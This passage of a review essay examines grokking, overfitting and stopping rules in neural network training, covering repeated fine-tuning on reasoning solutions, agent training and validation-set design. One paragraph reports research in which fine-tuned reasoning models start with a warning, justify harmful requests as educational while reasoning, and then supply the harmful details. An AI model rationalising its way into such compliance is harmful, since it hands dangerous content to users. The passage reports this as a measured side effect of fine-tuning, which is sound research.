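Meeting Li and colleagues' definition of memorisation does not show that a model has stored the text. The definition uses a loss threshold, and for chemistry they tried values between 1.5 and 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, a model typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of about 14%, and at 1.5 about 22%. A model that had stored the text would give most tokens a probability close to 100%.

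A low loss on training text is also not overfitting if the model has seen the text at most once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text can level off before the model has trained on it, and that earlier work might count this as generalisation. In modular arithmetic, however, grokking begins with a large gap in performance between training and held-out examples. Establishing a similar gap here would require applying the same loss criterion to text from the same sources that was never in the training data. If the loss levelled off at the same time on both kinds of text, there would be no overfitting phase to explain. A model can still overfit in the usual sense if it repeats its pretraining data many times.

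The way the groups were selected could also produce a delay on its own. Texts selected because their loss is stable after a certain checkpoint will have a flat loss curve from then on, while questions selected because the model answers them reliably after a later checkpoint will show a rise in accuracy around that point. Any such pair in which the texts stabilise first will therefore show a plateau followed by a jump.

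The texts are likely to stabilise first, because Li and colleagues concentrated on groups that the model memorised early. If four groups of texts stabilise at checkpoints 1 to 4, and we match them at random with question groups that stabilise at checkpoints 1 to 10, the texts stabilise at checkpoint 2.5 on average and the questions at 5.5. That is an average delay of three checkpoints between unrelated groups. Li and colleagues added to the problem by setting thresholds so that only 20–25% of texts counted as memorised, which meant they compared some of the easiest texts with questions of mixed difficulty.

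If the matching were random, texts that stabilise later would have shorter delays on average, but Li and colleagues found longer ones. This is some evidence of a real relationship, though it rests on only four pairs. Shuffling the matches many times and counting how often the same pattern appears would be a useful check.

The routing measures are an interesting description of how OLMoE changes, but the evidence that they track generalisation is weak. Across the four subjects, the correlation with benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 for pathway distance, between 0.92 and 0.99 for pathway consistency, and between −0.07 and 0.79 for training loss. However, Li and colleagues used only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, and the rank correlations they report are consistent with about four to six checkpoints per subject. Any measure that steadily rises or falls during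 training will correlate strongly with rising accuracy over so few checkpoints.

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar illustrate this danger with a deliberately absurd example. They rounded the weights of networks that showed double descent or grokking and counted the prime numbers among them, and the count closely tracked test performance. Routing is a far more plausible indicator than prime numbers, but it would have to predict accuracy in other models and training runs. Li and colleagues also give a theorem linking simpler routing to better generalisation, but it assumes a one-layer model with a fixed router, so it does not explain why routing changes during training.

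### How often these effects occur in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking and double descent hardly occur in real applications. Studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally show no double descent. Grokking mostly appears on small algorithmic datasets, and attempts to find its standard form in realistic settings have failed. Jeffares and van der Schaar say researchers have produced it on other kinds of data only by greatly enlarging the starting weights. The choice of measure can also make grokking look more dramatic, since a sudden jump in accuracy may correspond to a less remarkable change in the loss.

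This is a good reason not to expect a sudden late improvement in validation accuracy from an ordinary network. The OLMoE study challenges the argument most directly, but its evidence for a delay is too weak to overturn it. Jeffares and van der Schaar do grant that adversarial robustness and out-of-domain performance can keep improving after standard validation performance has levelled off, and they cite structural grokking for the out-of-domain case. An ordinary validation set measures neither, so the rarity of grokking on such sets is weak evidence about how often either one improves late in training.

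## Language models trained past the validation-loss minimum

OLMoE trained on most of its text only once, so it had little chance to overfit. When developers train a language model on the same small dataset many times, its validation loss falls and then rises, much as an image classifier's does. Several experiments have continued training well past that minimum, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The models often kept getting better at answering questions, but some lost other abilities or became easier to damage.

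### Repeated text in pretraining

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, pretrained a language model with 1 billion weights for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens of text. Validation loss fell and then rose, but the model kept improving on multiple-choice benchmarks after the rise began.

Their explanation starts from how these benchmarks are scored. For each question, the answer with the lowest loss counts as the model's choice. Only the differences between answers matter, whereas validation loss measures the absolute probability the model assigns to a text. Suppose the loss is 2.0 on the right answer and 2.2 on the wrong ones, and further training raises these to 3.0 and 3.5. The model now assigns every answer a lower probability, but the gap in favor of the right one has grown from 0.2 to 0.5.

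Ni and colleagues measured this gap throughout the run, averaging it over the questions in each benchmark. The right answers already had a clearly lower loss than the wrong ones at the first measurement, after 3,600 steps, or a little over one pass through the data. Once the model began to overfit, the loss rose on both right and wrong answers, but the gap kept widening.

They take the widening gap as a sign that the model was getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On its own, the gap is weak evidence, because a model that only grew more confident could show a wider average gap while choosing the same answers. The improvement in benchmark scores is better evidence, because it requires the model to change some of its answers.

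An ordinary language model trained repeatedly on the same 1 billion tokens scored a modest 41% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and 29% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Guessing would give 25% on either.

Repeating text is also a limited substitute for new text. Ni and colleagues cite a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that repeating data up to about four times hardly raises the loss, but that the benefit of further repeats drops sharply. They also cite evidence that repeating even a small part of the data can do disproportionate harm. In their own experiments, repeating 10 billion tokens about ten times was only slightly worse than using 96 billion different tokens. But when they repeated 1 billion tokens 96 times, ordinary models with 8 billion weights did worse than those with 1 billion, because the larger models overfitted more.

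Part of the trouble may be that the model is trained on exactly the same prediction tasks in every pass. Ni and colleagues also trained diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same text provides new tasks. After 480 passes over 1 billion tokens, such a model reached 56% on HellaSwag and 33% on MMLU, and its scores were still rising. Diffusion models also use far more computation, which explains part of their advantage. But hiding a tenth of the input tokens also helped ordinary next-token models, although they still did worse than the diffusion models.

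### Repeating worked solutions

After pretraining, developers often use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example answers. To teach reasoning, they use worked solutions, usually written by another model, that may run to thousands of tokens before the final answer. Good solutions are expensive to produce, so some recipes train on a small set many times. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo et al., 2026) lists severe overfitting among the limitations of standard SFT.

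Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared repeating examples with adding new ones while keeping the number of weight updates fixed. They updated the weights after every example, so 51,200 updates could mean one epoch on 51,200 solutions or 32 epochs on 1,600. They trained a separate copy of the same pretrained model for each combination of dataset size and number of epochs. They used the learning rate that worked best for a single epoch on the full dataset, so any bias from this choice should favour that single epoch over repetition.

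The table gives average accuracy on three sets of questions: the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The last column gives the share of tokens in the training solutions that Olmo3-7B predicted correctly from the preceding text.

| Epochs | Solutions | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens predicted (Olmo3-7B) |
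|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17% | 15% | 8% | 76% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 37% | 33% | 29% | 92% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 39% | 38% | 26% | 98% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 39% | 36% | 23% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38% | 30% | 12% | 100% |

Repetition more than doubled the accuracy of all three models, even though validation loss rose substantially with more epochs. Olmo3-7B's accuracy levelled off once it had memorised its training solutions. The two Qwen models' accuracy then declined, and the smaller one memorised faster and peaked earlier. Each row also has fewer solutions than the one above it, so we cannot tell how much of the decline comes from extra repetition and how much from the loss of variety.

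These models improved while they were memorising and stopped improving when they had finished, so this pattern is not grokking. Kopiczko and colleagues used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot have created the pressure towards efficient circuits that Varma and colleagues describe. Kopiczko and colleagues call the link between memorising the solutions and solving new problems an open question.

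### How much of the gain is learning to finish

Many of the models' responses never reached a final answer. Kopiczko and colleagues allowed up to 30,000 tokens per response, but after one epoch Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its responses. After 32 epochs it finished 89%. Unfinished responses count as wrong, so a model can raise its score considerably just by learning to finish its responses within the limit.

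For GPQA, they report how often the finished responses were right:

| Epochs | Responses finished | Right, of all responses | Right, of finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

These overall scores are somewhat higher than in their main results, which give 34% after 16 epochs. In both sets of results, accuracy on finished responses hardly changed, so the whole gain on this test came with the increase in finished responses. If the one-epoch model had picked one of the four options at random whenever it failed to finish, it would have scored about 31%, nearly two thirds of the way from 13% to 40%.

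However, the one-epoch model may have finished mainly the easier questions. If so, a model that later finished nearly all of them with the same accuracy would have become better at the harder ones. The averages over all three tests fit this. After one epoch, 17% of responses were right and 24% were finished, so about seven in ten finished responses were right. After 32 epochs, a little over four in ten finished responses were right. On AIME, guessing cannot explain the additional correct answers, because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

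Repetition therefore led the model to complete correct solutions to problems on which it had previously reached the output limit. It is unclear whether the one-epoch model was unable to solve those problems or had got most of the way and failed to stop. Kopiczko and colleagues do not report a test that could distinguish the two, such as interrupting the model's reasoning before the limit and requiring an answer.

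### Wrong answers and weak teachers

If the models were learning new mathematics from the worked solutions, it should matter whether those solutions are right. Kopiczko and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems, separated its solutions by whether the final answer was correct, and trained Olmo3-7B on one group or the other. After 16 epochs on 400 solutions, the results were:

| Final answers in training | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
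|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 23.4% | 37.3% | 34.2% |
| All wrong | 29.3% | 40.0% | 33.3% |

The model learned at least as much from the wrong solutions as from the correct ones, so it wasn't simply learning correct answers. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems and so contained more demanding reasoning. The quality of the reasoning may still matter, because a solution with a wrong answer may consist mostly of sound steps.

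Another experiment used solutions written by the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. With 6,400 updates, Olmo3-7B scored 2.2% after one epoch and 21.6% after 32 epochs on just 200 of these solutions. A model with 7 billion weights is unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from 200 solutions written by a model less than a tenth its size. More plausibly, the solutions taught it to reason at length before answering, using mathematics it had already learned.

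The teacher's quality mattered more with more updates. When the number of updates rose from 6,400 to 25,600, the best share of problems that Olmo3-7B solved in at least one of several attempts fell from 54.0% to 49.5% with the small teacher. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, that share rose from 55.0% to 66.6%.

### A dip before the improvement

A model can also look worse after short fine-tuning than it would after longer training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics solutions with verified answers. After one epoch, the model was much better at mathematics but only slightly better at programming and science, and it was worse at following instructions. This agrees with earlier reports that gains from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) do not carry over to other domains.

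When training continued for eight epochs, several benchmark scores dipped, recovered and ended above those of the pretrained model. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% on science questions and from 64.2% to 68.9% on instruction following, while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7% to 66.0%. The model's responses were often longest when its scores were lowest, and at that stage it repeatedly explored unproductive paths. Later it checked its work more often and reached better answers with fewer tokens.

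A stopping rule based on the programming or science scores could have ended training during the dip. The dip comes early, when the model has not yet learned the training solutions well, so it is not an overfitting phase. Ren and colleagues attribute it to too little training. The recovery shows that short runs can miss a later improvement in other domains, but it does not show that overfitting causes that improvement.

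To find out when overfitting does set in, they doubled the training to 16 epochs. With the usual gradually decreasing learning rate, most scores stayed level or continued to improve. When the learning rate was doubled and held constant, all scores eventually fell, including in mathematics, and responses grew longer again. The number of epochs a model can train for before overfitting therefore depends heavily on the learning rate.

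Ren and colleagues also found an advantage for repetition. They compared eight passes over 2,500 solutions with one pass over 20,000, using the same number of updates and examples per update. AIME 2024 accuracy was 61.7% with repetition and 48.0% without. Eight passes over all 20,000 reached 66.0%. They take this to mean that variety also helps, but that run used eight times as many examples per update, which may explain part of the gain.

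The 4-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen3 recovered from the dip but gained less than the 14-billion-weight version. The 1.7-billion-weight version gained little or got worse on every test, and its responses stayed long. Ren and colleagues interpret this as the small model copying the length of the solutions without learning how they work.

The fine-tuned models became less safe even where their reasoning improved. When Ren and colleagues gave them harmful requests, the models complied much more often than before fine-tuning. They would begin with a warning, then find a justification while reasoning, such as an educational purpose, and finally provide the harmful details. Such justifications appeared in 6.3% of responses before fine-tuning and 67.3% afterwards. When the training examples kept the final solutions but omitted the long reasoning, the justifications appeared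 in 31.0% of responses, and safety declined much less.

The long reasoning in the training examples therefore seems to matter more than their mathematical content. Both versions were trained for the same number of epochs, so the comparison does not show that overfitting caused the damage. Still, a checkpoint with better reasoning scores can be worse in a way those scores do not measure.

### Extra epochs and instruction-following

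Longer fine-tuning was less useful on a set of practical tasks. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), a study from the company Baseten, describes training models with about 8 billion weights on data from four customers. With 5,000 examples per task, validation loss was lowest by about the second epoch and then rose in every run. By the eighth epoch it was 40–120% higher on the harder tasks.

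Another language model scored how well the trained models did their tasks. O'Neill and colleagues report that this score held steady or rose through eight epochs, but they say in their conclusion that it did not improve. Any gain was far smaller than the doubling of accuracy that Kopiczko and colleagues found with extra epochs. The score is also a limited measure, because each answer in the training examples had been revised until it passed the same evaluation.

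Some models became worse at following general instructions. O'Neill and colleagues measured this with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations of model, method and task. In one of the worst cases, Qwen3-8B trained on a support task scored 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight.

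Repetition may not be the only cause of this decline. Two eight-epoch runs reached almost the same validation loss, but the one with a decreasing learning rate scored 0.39 on IFEval and the one with a constant learning rate scored 0.15. Much of the decline from the 0.78 that the models scored before fine-tuning was also already present after two epochs.

These results are compatible with the ones on reasoning. Ren and colleagues used models that had not been instruction-tuned, so these had less of this skill to lose. The targets also differ, and a model that has to write thousands of tokens and then stop may need more training than one that produces a customer's preferred kind of output.

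Kopiczko and colleagues tested for lost abilities and found that training repeatedly on 200 solutions lowered MMLU scores less than making the same number of updates on new solutions. But they scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, which does not test whether the model can still follow an instruction. Their result therefore does not rule out the kind of decline that O'Neill and colleagues saw.

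New examples may reduce the need for repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with an equal amount of training on 10,000, validation loss was lower in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Their follow-up measured task performance, but on only 50 examples per model, too few to settle which approach performs better on the task.

### Reasoning that breaks under further training

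Overfitting can also do damage that appears only later. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. One version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each, with the same number of updates. A third was trained on the first version's problems just as often, but with a new solution each time.

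All three then received further training that had nothing to do with mathematics. The mildest was one epoch of ordinary instruction tuning. Two harsher tests used three times the learning rate for twenty updates, either on the same kind of instructions or on short puzzles with bare answers. The table gives accuracy on 221 new mathematics problems, with the model always made to reason before answering:

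| First training | Right after it | After instruction tuning | After harsher instruction tuning | After bare-answer puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, repeated | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| 579 problems, new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The first and third versions were trained on the same problems equally often, so the damage came from repeating the same texts and not from having few problems. As with the diffusion models, a new exercise based on the same material avoided the harm. Sheikh also found the effect with solutions from a stronger model, in further training runs and in two other models. Under the harsher instruction tuning, the extra loss in accuracy ranged from about 13 to 61 percentage points across sets of repeated problems.

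After the harsher instruction tuning, five updates on 160 new solutions restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Twenty updates on chat responses that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics worked just as well. Sheikh concludes that fine-tuning suppresses the reasoning ability without erasing it. Without the additional updates, however, the fine-tuned model is still worse than the original.

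Accuracy right after the first training did not predict the damage, but a measure close to validation loss did. The model trained on repeated solutions assigned typical solutions by the original model about 10% less probability per token than the original did. The other two versions hardly differed from the original. This measure does not fully explain the damage. Sheikh trained a fourth version, without repetition, on solutions that stayed close to the original model's most probable choices. It moved three quarters as far from the original by the same measure, yet both harsher tests showed almost no damage.

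The finding has limits. About three passes over the solutions did no comparable harm to this model, though they did harm two others in one of the harsher tests. Mixing 6.25% of the original solutions into a gentler later stage prevented the damage. All the experiments used adapters, so full fine-tuning, which changes the original weights, might behave differently. Sheikh still makes a good case for testing a model after its next stage of training as well as before it, and cites a related result in which more epochs of reasoning SFT raised scores before reinforcement learning but lowered them afterwards.

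### New abstractions or existing abilities

A model that improves on new problems during an overfitting phase may have learned a new rule (acquisition) or become better at using rules from pretraining (elicitation). For reasoning SFT, most of the evidence favours elicitation, and Kopiczko and colleagues tentatively interpret their results this way too. Their models learned as much from wrong solutions as from right ones and could learn from a much weaker teacher, and much of the improvement coincided with the models finishing more of their responses.

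An experiment by Ren and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained models on solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The solutions involve trying steps, checking them and backtracking, but contain hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, and the model also improved at science and programming. It cannot have learned the competition's mathematics from the game. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but weaker at reasoning, improved only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

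Elicitation can still involve learning something general. A model that starts to check its work on science questions after practising on a number game has extended a procedure to cases unlike those in its training set, which counts as an abstraction by the definition used here. But fine-tuning may not have created the procedure. Sheikh cites evidence that at least one earlier Qwen model could check its work and backtrack before any fine-tuning.

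Sheikh came closest to a direct test by asking Qwen3.5-9B to multiply two five-digit numbers in base 7, using at most 2,048 tokens. The original model succeeded only 0.2% of the time. After training on many worked solutions once each, it solved 66.3% of new problems, but after the same number of updates on a smaller, repeated set, it solved only 37.9%. Repetition therefore lost its advantage when the model had to learn a procedure.

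This is one artificial task, and the original model already had some of the skill. Given four times as many tokens, it solved most of a small sample of these problems, so training mostly taught it a shorter way to multiply. The model trained on repeated solutions also made only about eight passes over them, whereas Kopiczko and colleagues went beyond 128.

A better experiment would start with a task that the pretrained model cannot do even with many attempts and plenty of space. A short test would usually miss an ability that the model shows only rarely. If it solves a problem 0.2% of the time, it has a 3% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and an 86% chance in 1,000. The answers must also be hard to guess. A thousand random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one 63% of the time, while a long product in base 7 is practically impossible to guess.

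One would then train the model in the three ways Sheikh used, with equal numbers of updates, and save checkpoints from before the validation-loss minimum until long after it. The test problems should differ systematically from the training problems, for example by using longer numbers. The model should have to answer even if it has not finished reasoning. As a control, one could train another copy on responses that show only the format of reasoning.

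If the model began to solve the longer problems only after validation loss started to rise, and the format-only copy never solved them, that would be good evidence that the model had learned a new rule during the overfitting phase. If the model trained on fresh solutions learned the same rule without any rise in validation loss, then overfitting was not necessary for learning it. If repetition helped only on tasks that the original model could already solve in some of many attempts, the gains from long fine-tuning would come from eliciting abilities the model already had.

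## Choosing when to stop

Training past the usual stopping point may produce a general ability that appears late, but it may also destroy one that appeared early, because some general abilities fade while the training loss is still falling. Other damage shows only when the model goes through its next stage of training. Whoever chooses the stopping point needs measurements that can detect these changes, and must decide how much computation to use waiting for an improvement that may not happen.

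### General abilities that fade

In-context learning is the ability to learn a new task from examples in the input, without any change to the weights. A language model does this when it is given a few invented words with their meanings and then uses one correctly. This ability counts as an abstraction here because the same procedure works for words that never occurred in training.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of labelled images, each followed by one more image to label. The network could copy the label from an earlier image of the same class in the sequence, or it could store the labels in its weights, since each class kept the same label throughout training. To measure in-context learning separately, they used test sequences in which the network could get the right answer only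 from the examples in the sequence.

Accuracy on these test sequences rose early in training and later fell, as the network came to rely on stored labels. The training loss decreased throughout. An ordinary validation set would probably have missed the change, because the network's earlier and later methods both work on sequences like those in training. Such a set also misses structural grokking, where the late change is an improvement.

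In-context learning faded in networks of several sizes. A penalty on large weights made it last longer. This fits Varma and colleagues' idea of efficiency, since storing labels takes more capacity with each added class, while a circuit that copies labels from the input need not grow.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied what replaces in-context learning after it fades. They found a hybrid strategy, in which the network remembers which label belongs to each class and uses this memory to pick out a label that is present in the sequence. The two strategies compete, and the hybrid eventually becomes dominant. They also share parts of their circuits, and in this set-up in-context learning could not emerge quickly without the parts that training was slowly building for the hybrid.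 Using a simple mathematical model of this interaction, the researchers found a version of the task in which in-context learning emerged and stayed.

These results show that a network can reach a lower training loss while using a less general method. The networks were small and trained on artificial data, so the results do not show that large language models lose in-context learning. Saving checkpoints protects against losing an ability only if someone also tests the checkpoints for it.

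### Longer pretraining and later fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a model after pretraining it, so the best pretrained checkpoint is the one that gives the best model after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with 1 billion weights. After instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

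They attribute this to growing sensitivity, meaning that as pretraining continues, the same change to the weights does more damage to what the model has learned. This was true of random changes as well as those made by fine-tuning, so the problem does not depend on a conflict between the old task and the new one.

The 2% drop in benchmark scores is small and does not show that the model lost an abstraction. The pretrained model was still improving, so this is not overfitting in the usual sense. But as with Sheikh's models trained on repeated solutions, the weakness appears only after the next stage of training. A developer who plans to fine-tune can check for it by running a short, standard fine-tuning job on several pretrained checkpoints and comparing the results.

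### Ending a run and choosing a checkpoint

Apicella and colleagues compared these two decisions and found that a signal can be good for one and bad for the other. They trained small networks on tabular data, and ResNet-50s, a larger standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

The table gives results for networks trained with cross-entropy. In the worst 5% of runs, the test score fell short of the best score in the complete run by at least the figure shown, expressed as a proportion of that best score. Macro-F1 scores each class, penalising both missed examples and false alarms, then averages the scores so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

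| Data and target | Validation signal | Signal only chooses the checkpoint | Signal also ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | Cross-entropy | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | C-Loss | 21.8% | 38.7% |
| Images, accuracy | Accuracy | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Images, accuracy | Cross-entropy | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Images, accuracy | C-Loss | 1.6% | 1.6% |

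On tabular data, macro-F1 was the best of these signals for choosing a checkpoint but the worst for deciding when to end the run. One likely reason it did badly at ending runs is that it changes in jumps. The smallest datasets had 1,000 examples, which left about 135 for validation, so accuracy could change only in steps of 0.74 percentage points, and macro-F1 is similarly coarse. It can easily go 20 epochs without reaching a new best value while the network is still improving. Cross-entropy reflects small changes in every probability, so its curve is smoother. Apicella and colleagues did not vary the size of the validation set, so they did not test this explanation.

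On images, validation cross-entropy was equally bad for deciding when to stop training and for choosing among all the checkpoints of a full run. This suggests that the problem was the metric rather than the run ending early. We would expect this result if a few confident mistakes dominated the loss.

C-Loss limits the influence of such mistakes. In simplified form, with the setting used here, the loss on one example is

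1 − e^(−2u²)

where u is the gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer. However confident a mistake is, it cannot cost more than about 0.86. In the ten-example illustration from the beginning, where cross-entropy favoured the less accurate network, mean C-Loss falls from 0.32 to 0.09 and so selects the more accurate one.

C-Loss was not reliable everywhere, as the tabular results show. When the image networks were trained with C-Loss, every signal for macro-F1 did much worse at ending the run than at choosing a checkpoint. With macro-F1 itself as the signal, the shortfall was 3.7% for choosing a checkpoint and 97.2% for ending the run. Patience can run out before a late improvement, but in some of these runs it must have run out on a plateau near the start, because a network that falls 97% short has learned almost nothing.

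Apicella and colleagues suggest, as future work, rules that use one function to end a run and another to select the checkpoint. With enough compute, researchers can already do a simple version of this by training for a fixed budget, saving checkpoints along the way, and choosing among them with the measure they care about. This takes more computation than stopping early, but it includes the later checkpoints in the comparison.

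### When the loss and the task come apart

Validation loss can be especially misleading for agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps and read the result of each one. Developers often train them on demonstrations by a stronger model or a scripted expert. The validation loss then measures how much probability the agent gives to the exact words of a held-out demonstration, given the demonstration's earlier steps. In use, the agent has to continue from its own earlier steps, including its mistakes, and it can reach the right result by steps that differ from the demonstration.

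*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes training a model with 3 billion weights as an agent that answers HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The agent could search up to four times before answering. It learned from one to four demonstrations for each of 1,000 questions, in runs of three, five or seven epochs. After every epoch, it answered 3,000 held-out questions.

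In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded validation curve, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch. The most accurate checkpoint always came from epoch 3 or later. Selecting by validation loss would have lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9. In the run with the largest difference, accuracy was 45.4% after one epoch and 51.7% after three, and it peaked at 52.1% after six. Most of the gain therefore came within two more epochs, far sooner than in grokking.

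These gaps in score are probably a little too large, because they compare the loss-selected checkpoint with the highest of several noisy scores, and the same questions were used both to pick the highest and to measure it. The bias is likely to be about a point (calculated below), so most of the median gap remains.

The same pattern lasts longer in household tasks. In ALFWorld, a text-only simulator, an agent types commands to find objects and move, clean, heat or cool them. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with adapters on expert demonstrations for up to 50 epochs and tested checkpoints along the way. Validation loss reached its minimum within the first few epochs and then rose steadily, but the agent's success often kept improving and in several settings was highest near the end of training. The same happened in ScienceWorld, a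 simulator of elementary science experiments.

Success also rose on types of task that were not in the training set. The agents had practised placing, cleaning and examining objects, and the harder test involved heating objects, cooling them or placing two at once. Success on these tasks is better evidence of a general skill than success on a familiar task in a new room. It is unclear how much of that skill the agents learned during the overfitting phase, because the model already contained a good deal of information about households and the harder tasks reuse steps from the easier ones.

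Longer training did not reliably improve performance. Some curves dropped sharply late in training, so the last checkpoint could be much worse than an earlier one. Ferraz and colleagues therefore used fixed budgets for their main experiments, 10 epochs for ALFWorld and 30 for ScienceWorld. These budgets are compromises between performance, compute and stability, and there is no evidence that they would suit another task.

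Their main experiments also show that changing the training examples can improve results without a longer run. An agent based on Ministral 3-8B was trained for 10 epochs and could consult two relevant past attempts during the test. It succeeded on 67.2% of the harder ALFWorld tasks when its training examples did not include such attempts, and on 88.5% when they did.

Validation loss remains the natural choice for these models when someone will rely on the predicted probabilities. It also takes little compute to measure, because the agent does not have to carry out any tasks, and a rise may warn of hidden damage, as in Sheikh's models that lost their reasoning under further training. A sensible response to a rise is to start measuring task performance directly and to keep training only while that measure justifies it.

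### Validation cases unlike the training data

Success on the target task can be as uninformative as the loss if the validation cases are too similar to the training data, as in Murty and colleagues' experiments with sentences. Out-of-distribution validation avoids this by including cases where a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

Ferraz and colleagues show a practical way to build such a set when nobody knows which shortcut to look for. They divided the tasks in each simulator into groups, trained on some groups and kept the others for testing, because they considered the official test tasks too similar to the training tasks. An agent based on Ministral 3-8B, trained without access to past attempts, succeeded on 98.6% of new tasks from the training groups but only 34.4% of tasks from the other groups. A developer who tracked only the first figure would have seen almost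 no room for improvement.

The result depends on how the validation cases differ from the training cases. Wang and colleagues trained transformers to combine facts, and the models learned to handle new pairs of facts they had practised combining, but not pairs of facts they hadn't. A validation set of the first kind of pair would therefore support training for longer, while one of the second kind would show no progress. Accuracy can also swing up and down, as it did in Qin and colleagues' networks, so a patience rule may end the run during a temporary dip. Saving many checkpoints and comparing them on a second sample of cases is safer, though the final test then needs a third sample.

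Someone with plenty of cases that separate the two rules can also train on some of them. In Ahuja and colleagues' experiment, training on 10,000 such sentences removed the delay altogether. But success on similar sentences then no longer shows that the network can extend a rule beyond its training data. This hardly matters if the aim is a working model, but testing whether a network can discover the rule on its own requires keeping those cases out of training.

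### Signals that need no validation set

Training-token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training examples that a model predicts correctly, takes almost no extra computation to measure. In Kopiczko and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, it levelled off at about the same time as the benefit of repetition. But it does not distinguish a network that will later generalize (grok) from one that will only ever memorize, because both reach perfect training accuracy early. It is therefore useful mainly where it tracked success in earlier runs with a similar model and similar data.

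Measurements inside the network might distinguish the two cases, but Nanda and colleagues' measures require the finished circuit, and nobody has shown that the tree score for sentence networks predicts when a particular run will change. Prakash and Martin's correlation traps address the opposite problem, in which a network loses a rule late in training.

A forecast from the first few epochs would be more useful. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed one in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*. They found that when a network's training curve shows certain slow oscillations early on, the network is likely to grok if training continues for long enough. They detected these oscillations by applying a Fourier transform, which splits the curve into waves of different frequencies, and measuring the strength of the slowest waves. The aim is to find promising settings without training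 a network to the end on each one.

The method predicts whether a network will grok but not when, so it cannot be used to set the patience for early stopping. The oscillations may also be a side effect of settings that happen to favour grokking, such as a high learning rate. In that case, they might not predict grokking with a different optimiser or task.

Even with an accurate detector, the chance that a flagged run will generalise late depends on how common late generalisation is. Suppose the detector flags 90% of the runs that will generalise late and 10% of those that will not. If half of all runs generalise late, a flagged run has a 90% chance of doing so. If only one run in twenty does, that chance falls to 32%, so most flags are false alarms. Small algorithmic tasks may resemble the first case. Ordinary image classifiers, in which grokking seems to be rare, are probably closer to the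 second.

### How many validation cases to use

Differences between neighbouring checkpoints are often small, so the number of validation cases limits how well anyone can choose between them. What matters is how often two checkpoints differ in whether they get a case right. If they differ on a share d of N cases, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about

√(d/N)

and a 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction. With d = 20%, the numbers are as follows:

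| Validation cases | 95% margin for the difference |
|---|---|
| 61 | ±11 points |
| 500 | ±3.9 points |
| 3,000 | ±1.6 points |
| 8,000 | ±1.0 point |

The harder ALFWorld test had 61 tasks, which is enough to detect a large change, such as the gain from training with past attempts, but a 5-point rise or dip between two checkpoints is weak evidence of a real difference. The 3,000 HotpotQA questions are enough to show that the first epoch was too early, but too few to show whether 52.1% after six epochs is really better than 51.7% after three. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* treats reliable selection with a small evaluation budget as an open question.

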